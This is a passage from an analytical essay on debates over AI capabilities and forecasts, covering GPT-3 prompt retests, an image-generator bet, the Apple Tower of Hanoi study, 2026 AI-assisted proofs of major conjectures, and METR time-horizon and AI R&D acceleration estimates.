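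Davis and Marcus pointed out that Alexander had retested only failures, so he could detect improvement but not deterioration. If GPT-3 had not changed, and answered any prompt acceptably 45% of the time, it would still appear to have fixed 45% of its earlier failures on average, and it would get at least four out of six right about a quarter of the time. The real chance was probably lower, because some prompts are harder than others, but six prompts were too few to show whether GPT-3 had improved. However, Davis and Marcus marked strictly. They failed one answer about eating soup without a spoon that they thought was fine except for suggesting a fork.

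Another of Davis's tests supports Alexander's argument. In 2018, Marcus used a story about two children, Chloe and Alexander, and a cat to show what machine readers could not do. In *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (2022), Davis mentions about ten runs with that story in which GPT-3 gave the right answer. He left them out of a collection he described as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure".

Marcus accepted that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2 and that some of his examples no longer worked. But he argued that the general problems remained because the systems still had no model of the world. He also suggested that OpenAI might have added his published prompts to its secret training data. Alexander had tried to guard against this by comparing each prompt with a similar one of his own, and found no sign of cheating.

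In March 2022, *Is Open AI Cooking the Books on GPT-3* had presented other circumstantial evidence. A question about a meaningless correlation used to draw rambling replies about corn, krill and North Korean phones, but GPT-3 now answered every time that there was no known reason for the correlation. That could be a correction aimed at one question, but Davis and Marcus found the 2022 version less variable in general. Programming problems provide better evidence that exposure to a test can inflate a score. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026), Mitchell recalls that GPT-4 did exceptionally well on problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones.

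Even an honest fix might correct only the known example. To find out whether a class of failures is shrinking, researchers would need to write new questions of the same kind for each model, using a method chosen in advance, and compare the failure rates. Neither side did this. Marcus instead offered to bet that he and Davis could find many failures in GPT-4 within a day. Alexander declined in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* (2022) because he expected them to succeed. Success would have proved little, since anyone given a day could find many mistakes in a person's reasoning too. Alexander put the same questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, compared with GPT-3's 63%.

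### A bet on five pictures

Alexander did bet $100 with a reader called Vitor. Image generators of 2022 often attached the right things to the wrong objects. Asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Vitor thought that solving this would require an actual model of the world, while Alexander expected ordinary progress to be enough.

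They agreed on five prompts. For Alexander to win, a model had to get every detail right in at least one of ten attempts, on at least three of the five prompts, by June 2025. DALL-E 2 had managed none. Three months into the bet, Alexander's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* (2022) claimed victory with pictures from Google's Imagen. Readers objected, and a professional team of image raters credited Imagen with only one prompt. The same team credited DALL-E 3 with two in January 2024. On 1 June 2025 GPT-4o got all five, as Alexander reported in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. The agreed judge, the pseudonymous writer Gwern, confirmed the win. Gwern was a well-known advocate of scaling, but the win didn't depend on a generous judge, because GPT-4o got two more prompts than it needed.

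The result counts heavily against Vitor's prediction. It is weaker evidence about scaling, because the terms covered only what a model could draw, not how its makers had improved it. The prompts had also been public for three years. When Alexander asked for a more complicated picture, with a fox, a raven, a key, a basketball and a newspaper headline, GPT-4o still got it slightly wrong. He compared this to a person trying to hold too many details in memory. Marcus and Davis had found a related weakness. Davis's *Reports on Informal Experiments* lists a December 2024 piece on image generators' "persistent trouble with compositionality and parts".

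### Is predicting text a narrow task?

The strongest argument for scaling, which does not depend on these prompts, is that a language model's progress is not confined to a narrow task. A model learns by predicting the next word in text of every kind, including novels, proofs, recipes and arguments. It can better predict how the scene from *Farmer Boy* continues if it somehow represents the fact that Mr. Thompson did not know his wallet was missing. In a 2023 interview quoted by Mitchell, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever argued that a network trained to predict text accurately is "learning a world model". If he is right, better prediction across all subjects is progress on the hard problem, and GPT-3 differs from Watson in a way that matters to Marcus and Davis's argument.

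There was some evidence for this. GPT-3 had roughly 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2, and it could do things its makers had not specifically trained it to do, such as translate, unscramble words and add three-digit numbers. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern argued that networks given more data and computation generalise better and show new abilities, and noted that most people, himself included, had not expected the gains from size to continue. Alexander made what he called an irresponsible guess that the brain has the equivalent of 100 trillion parameters, which would make GPT-3 roughly 1,000 times smaller. He didn't see how anyone could infer from GPT-3's mistakes that a much larger network would make them too.

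This shows only that Marcus had not ruled out scaling, not that scaling would work. Alexander himself was close to 50-50 on whether world-modelling emerges from pattern-matching in this way. He gave a 66% chance that by 2030 a deep-learning language model would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning. He gave only a 40% chance that AGI would arrive without another major change of method.

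One objection is that a broad task doesn't guarantee a broad ability. A network could become better at predicting text by learning millions of local regularities, each useful only for a certain kind of sentence. In an interview with Hoffmann, *Not on the Best Path*, Marcus describes a similar failure in a small network he trained in 1998 to copy binary numbers, using only even ones. It could copy new even numbers but systematically failed on odd ones. Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so the training examples never required the network to produce a 1 in the last place. A person who had learned the rule "copy the number" would have had no difficulty. Marcus thinks that today's models have the same weakness when a problem is far from their training data. Even if he is right, a model might be extremely useful, because very broad training data leaves fewer problems outside it.

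### What came after pure scaling

In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025), Marcus argued that investors had spent about half a trillion dollars on the premise that more data and more chips would produce AGI, and that the premise had failed. Elon Musk said that Grok 3 used 15 times the computation of Grok 2, yet Marcus found that it invented an earthquake in Montana and could not label the parts of a bicycle. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also acknowledged a debate about whether scaling had hit a wall.

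Companies were turning to test-time compute, which means letting a model spend longer working on an answer. Marcus expected this to help for a while, mainly in mathematics and programming, where companies can generate huge numbers of problems with answers that a computer can check. He doubted it would work in open-ended settings.

He seems to have been right that enlarging the older kind of model was not enough. On ARC-AGI, for example, the decisive gains came from reasoning models. The mathematical proofs of 2026 also fit his account of where the new methods would work best.

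But he underestimated how far those methods would go. In February 2025 he wrote that companies were making "mild improvements". *AI in 2025* cites three measures by which progress that year was as fast as it had been over the whole preceding era of language models, though its author did not find the numbers convincing on their own. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 then rose very quickly in 2026. The reasoning models were also language models with further training, not the systems with built-in symbolic knowledge that Marcus and Davis had recommended. Making a model generate more reasoning and training it on more problems with checkable answers both use more computation. A bet on deep learning in 2022 would have done well, and better than a bet on size alone. Outsiders cannot tell precisely how much each method contributed, because companies disclose little about how they build their models. OpenAI has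 not even revealed the number of parameters in its more recent ones.

### The Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025 researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on progressively larger versions of four puzzles. The best known puzzle is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so seven discs need 127 moves and eight need 255. The models had to write out every move correctly.

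Marcus writes in *A knockout blow for LLMs* that Anthropic's Claude solved the seven-disc puzzle less than 80% of the time and almost never solved it with eight. OpenAI's o3-mini did no better. Giving the models the correct procedure did not help. Marcus called it "truly embarrassing" that they failed at a puzzle an AI program had solved in 1957, and he thought such models had only a remote chance of reaching AGI.

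Critics replied that the test caused much of the failure. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, thought this was another trick question, so long that the models ran out of space to answer. With 15 discs the solution has 32,767 moves, more than the models could write. With nine or more discs, Claude sometimes explained that the list would be too long and described the method instead, and the researchers scored that as a failure. Another puzzle, about getting pairs of people across a river, has no solution for six or more pairs with the boat size given in the study's main text.

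These objections do not explain the eight-disc result, because eight discs was well within the models' limits. Occasional slips do not explain it either. If Claude had solved seven discs 80% of the time and its errors were independent, it would have got each move right about 99.8% of the time and should have solved eight discs about 64% of the time. The models were clearly bad at carrying out a long procedure by hand.

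That does not necessarily show an inability to reason. Marcus admitted that many people also fail with eight discs, and called this a weakness in the argument. He answered that AGI should combine human flexibility with a computer's reliability, which is a reasonable goal but a higher standard than competence across many kinds of task. He continued to defend the study in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*. The same models could write a short program that solved the puzzle for any number of discs. Marcus objected that their code was not always reliable, but a person who wrote such a program would usually get credit for understanding the puzzle.

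A failure can therefore mislead in the same way as a benchmark win. Failing a test is weak evidence that a system lacks an ability if a system with that ability would probably fail too, and on the 15-disc puzzle failure was certain.

### Jagged intelligence

Mitchell's June 2026 essay in The Yale Review attributes both kinds of mistake to "jagged intelligence", meaning that an AI system can be excellent at some problems and surprisingly bad at others that look similar. Among people, skill at one task often predicts skill at related ones. Someone who can solve advanced mathematical problems, for example, can almost certainly do primary-school arithmetic. An AI system's success or failure at one task is a less reliable guide to how it will do on related ones.

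She gives an example from another Apple study. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190, because small kiwis still count. The tested models did substantially worse when a problem included an irrelevant detail like this. Sutskever, who in 2023 had credited networks with learning a world model, said in late 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

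Most of Mitchell's examples come from models that were at least a year old when she wrote, and given the history of Marcus's prompts, the latest models may not share these failures. Her broader claim is that such unevenness has persisted as models have improved, even though it appears in different places. She recommends the methods of psychologists who study babies and animals, who cannot assume that a correct response has the same cause as it would in an adult human. They run control experiments, changing one feature of a task at a time to find out what the response depends on. The kiwi study did this by comparing each problem with a version that differed only in the irrelevant detail. Its result is more informative than a single odd answer about cranberry juice because it identifies what caused the models to fail.

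## Mathematical proofs, claims of general intelligence and AI timelines in 2026

In early 2026 *Nature* published an essay by Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks titled "Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear". Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Marcus replied in the same journal, and Marcus posted a longer version of the reply. Marcus and Davis had mostly applied their argument to single tests, but this exchange was about whether all the test results together amount to general intelligence.

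### The exchange in *Nature*

The two sides define general intelligence differently. According to their critics, Chen and colleagues judge it by broad performance and treat success on the Turing test as evidence of AGI. In that test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through written conversation. Marcus and his co-authors prefer a 2007 definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which describes intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments. Marcus and his co-authors take this to require reliability and an ability to handle novelty, and they argue that current systems have too little of either.

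Passing the Turing test is only weak evidence that AGI has arrived. The reply mentions Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that reportedly passed by exploiting superficial cues and gullible judges.

The critics' evidence is mixed. They cite medical studies in which models still answered correctly when key inputs were missing, which suggests that they were not using those inputs. The models also became unstable when the questions changed slightly. In another study, which Quattrociocchi co-wrote, models often gave news outlets the same reliability ratings as people did, but when the evidence was thin, people withheld judgment while the models tended to give confident ratings. Both findings bear directly on reliability, but the economic evidence is less relevant. The critics cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, but productivity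 also depends on costs and on how quickly firms change their habits.

The reply is wrong that similarity to human behaviour "provides no insight" into whether a system has the core components of general intelligence. This claim is the strong reading of the illusory progress argument, which has the absurd consequences Rushing identified, and it conflicts with the reply's more careful statement that benchmark success is a "limited indicator". It also fits poorly with Legg and Hutter's definition, which covers what an agent achieves but not how.

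By the time of the reply, language models had solved a few of the open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The reply attributed these proofs mainly to fast searching and recombining of known techniques, and noted that some of the problems had stayed open because they were obscure. Language models produced far more mathematics within the year.

### The proofs of October and November

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, containing solutions to or progress on 372 problems. In *How OpenAI Beat Math*, Palazzolo compared mathematicians' likely mood to the anxiety software engineers had felt for months.

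One of the results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. It implies that, for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximations is as hard as solving the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can quickly check. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thought the proof introduced a completely new construction, which is difficult to describe as recombination. Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but thought that anyone who focused on this misunderstood how mathematics eventually benefits science and technology.

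Marcus responded the next day in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026). He acknowledged that the system "could be a legitimate step toward AGI", but said it could also have "no generality whatsoever" and just be a clever use of machine-generated training data and Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. He complained that nobody could tell which because OpenAI had not disclosed the procedure, the architecture or the failure rate.

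Then, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says that the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function all lie on a single line. It implies that the standard estimate of the number of primes below x is never wrong by much more than the square root of x.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes checking the proof, about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, on servers at the University of Waterloo. Every file compiled, the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, independently written checker found no errors.

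In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), Marcus called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but thought people were getting some things wrong about it. He argued that AI had not done it alone, because Alpöge had guided the work for months, and that it was not AGI, which would have needed no guide. The proof was enormous and, as far as Marcus had heard, introduced no new techniques. It also relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics built over years, and no such resource exists for medicine or business. He compared the result to the computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov, "an absolutely amazing use of brute force" that did not generalise to much else.

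Marcus is right about the guidance. Alpöge writes that he had the models working on a combination of two quite different ideas from a simpler setting, and that he found the right analogous situation for the real problem. But he also writes that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. The argument chains together standard constructions called theta lifts, and Claude proposed making the chain about √X links long for a sum of length X. Alpöge expected that suggestion to astonish other mathematicians, and he says there were tens of comparable ones. He has a conflict of interest because he works for the company that makes Claude, but he describes specific ideas as new, and his account does not sound like brute force.

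The proof's length turned out to be a poor objection. Five days after the announcement, there was a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length, and Rubinstein's checks confirmed that version too.

### Were these easy problems?

A critic could say that the Riemann hypothesis was easy all along, if an "easy" problem is one that suits a machine's methods. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about dangerous AI, anticipated a similar objection in a comment quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He wrote that, after AI's earlier successes, one could reasonably ask whether it was solving the famous problems that happened to be easier for it. But over three decades, people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the result to watch for.

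The old form of the argument does not fit for a second reason. SQuAD was supposed to measure reading, but a system could score well by matching words. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is a direct exercise of the ability to prove hard theorems, not a proxy for it. The October model and Claude can do advanced mathematics, at least some of the time and in Claude's case with expert help. It remains uncertain whether this ability carries over to anything else.

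Marcus's objection has therefore become one about the difference between verifiable and open-ended tasks, and it rests on a plausible mechanism. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. Computers can check millions of attempted proofs. Nobody can evaluate business strategies at that scale, and some would take years to succeed or fail.

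Marcus and Davis contrasted closed and open systems in 2019, and Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that verifiable methods would help mathematics more than other fields, so their argument is not simply a retreat. But it is a much narrower claim than saying that machines had made no progress on hard problems. It could also become impossible to refute if critics called a task verifiable only after a machine had done it.

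Some evidence points to a divide between the two kinds of task. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, included several tasks that call for judgment in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, but he said that a fuller understanding would need much more work.

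Ordinary office work falls in between. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that staff at Epoch, a research organisation, do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the output by the standards they apply to people. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. That is a high score for work that can't be checked automatically, but a report that meets two-thirds of its requirements may still need a person to redo it.

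Epoch's experience also counts against a sharp divide. Anson Ho, a senior researcher there, had earlier tested AI on tasks from his own job, and it failed all of them. The later collection was larger and allowed partial credit, so the results are not directly comparable, but they suggest that models are getting better at this kind of work.

Tasks probably differ by degree in how easily and quickly someone can measure success, and the models seem to be progressing from the tasks that are easiest to measure toward harder ones. Predictions about when AGI will arrive depend heavily on how far they will get.

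### Turning test results into dates

Many forecasts start from METR's "time horizon". METR records how long human experts take to complete each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which it has a 50% chance of success. In simplified form, the fitted curve is

log-odds of success = b × log₂(h / t),

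where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon, and b measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the log-odds are zero, which means a 50% chance.

Time horizons have grown exponentially. When METR published its first graph in March 2025, the writer Benjamin Todd observed that projecting the line forward appeared to lead to "AGI" by 2028. But METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs. The comparison is with someone new to the work, such as a recent hire, rather than a professional who knows the context. The tasks also come from a few technical fields and are cleaner than most real jobs, which involve other people and goals that a computer can't score.

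Marcus and Davis made a more basic objection in *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025). They praised the care that went into the tasks but thought the vertical axis made little sense. GPT-4 had a horizon of four minutes, but the time a person takes to count the words in a passage depends almost entirely on the passage's length. They argued that a different but equally reasonable choice of tasks might have given GPT-4 a horizon of 30 seconds or 20 minutes.

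A later statistical study partly supports them. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly with the logarithm of the time people take, as METR had assumed, so the axis is distorted in one region but still meaningful.

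In May 2026 Anthropic's model Mythos reached 16 hours on METR's graph, and many people on social media panicked. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objected that a 50% success rate does not show that a model is reliable, and he regards reliability as the central problem of generative AI. His objection concerns the robustness gap. If b in the formula were 0.7, an invented but plausible value, a model with a 16-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 4 hours, 95% of the time on tasks of about 52 minutes, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 10 minutes.

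The objection is limited because a stricter threshold delays the forecast without flattening the curve. Marcus himself noted that METR's 80% graph has the same general shape. By the same arithmetic, raising the horizon for 99% success from 10 minutes to 16 hours requires about 6.6 doublings. If horizons double every four months, as Newsroom America reports, and b stays the same, that would take a little over two years.

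His other objection is that exponential growth ends. He uses the term "trillion pound baby fallacy" for the assumption that a baby who doubles its weight in four months will go on doubling until college. The principle is undisputed, but it can't be used to predict when growth will stop, and recent forecasts have erred by underestimating progress. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra used METR's trend to predict a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March a new model had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, up from about 5, and Cotra (2026) already thought her forecast was much too conservative, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough.

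### Twice as fast at what?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) made the dispute more urgent by estimating that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can check little of the reasoning. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year before but left out the qualification "well-specified tasks", a small example of the illusory progress gap.

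Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, worked out some consequences in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). A model's capabilities depend on the computation used to train it and on better algorithms. If the two had contributed equally before, and computation kept growing at the old rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra assumes they improve two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms also takes both labour and computation for experiments. If these matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold speed-up requires four to nine times as much effective labour. Because ideas get harder to find, she settles on about ten times as much. In her "naive extrapolation", the acceleration compounds and leads to superintelligence within a year.

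Every step depends on the first measurement, which comes from an index of benchmark results. A sceptic can accept that the index is rising twice as fast but deny that general ability is. This distinction may matter least in AI research, because programs either run or fail and researchers can measure a new model's performance within days or weeks. Yudkowsky made the same point about the Riemann proof, arguing that the methods should work for anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. If AI research consists mainly of such work, progress on verifiable tasks could produce the general progress that Marcus thinks is missing. If it depends heavily on the judgment needed to design a useful evaluation, it could stall, as METR's judgment tasks suggest. Cotra, however, cites informal reports from Anthropic's staff that internal models speed up their work about twelvefold, though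 people who build a product may overrate it.

Data on work inside AI companies gives the sceptics some support. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google had released about their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or some 20 months at the four-month pace. A constant gap of that size would only be another delay, but Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. If the gap keeps widening, AGI dates based on benchmark trends will be too early by a growing margin, though a few months of data from one company cannot establish that it will.

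### Predictions and outcomes

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, note that few AI predictions have been resolved, which leaves little evidence for judging anyone's forecasting method. They also found that the framing of a survey question can shift the estimated date of AGI by ten to fifteen years. Narrower predictions are easier to check, such as when the Riemann hypothesis would be solved. According to Yudkowsky, a week before the proof appeared, forecasters expected a solution in 2035.

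In 2019 Marcus and Davis thought that driverless cars were "perhaps a decade or so away". Waymo opened rides with nobody at the wheel to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and later expanded to other American cities, so their prediction was too pessimistic about taxis in areas the company has mapped. There are still about three years left in that decade for cars that can replace a human driver anywhere. Their book was about this difference between working in limited conditions and working anywhere.

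In his May post, Marcus made a more precise forecast about the Remote Labor Index, which measures the share of online freelance projects an AI system can complete. He had a "strong intuition" that Mythos would score under 20%, and perhaps under 10%. A month earlier, MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) had mentioned findings that AI still failed at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. If that is a fair baseline, a score just below 20% would confirm his forecast but also mean that the success rate had roughly quadrupled, which would be very rapid progress on work much less tidy than a proof.

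At the end of 2024, Marcus also made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, about ten tasks that AI might learn to do. In his September 2026 post on GPT-6 Astra, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them. He has a stake in the outcome, and he published the post a month before OpenAI released its mathematics.
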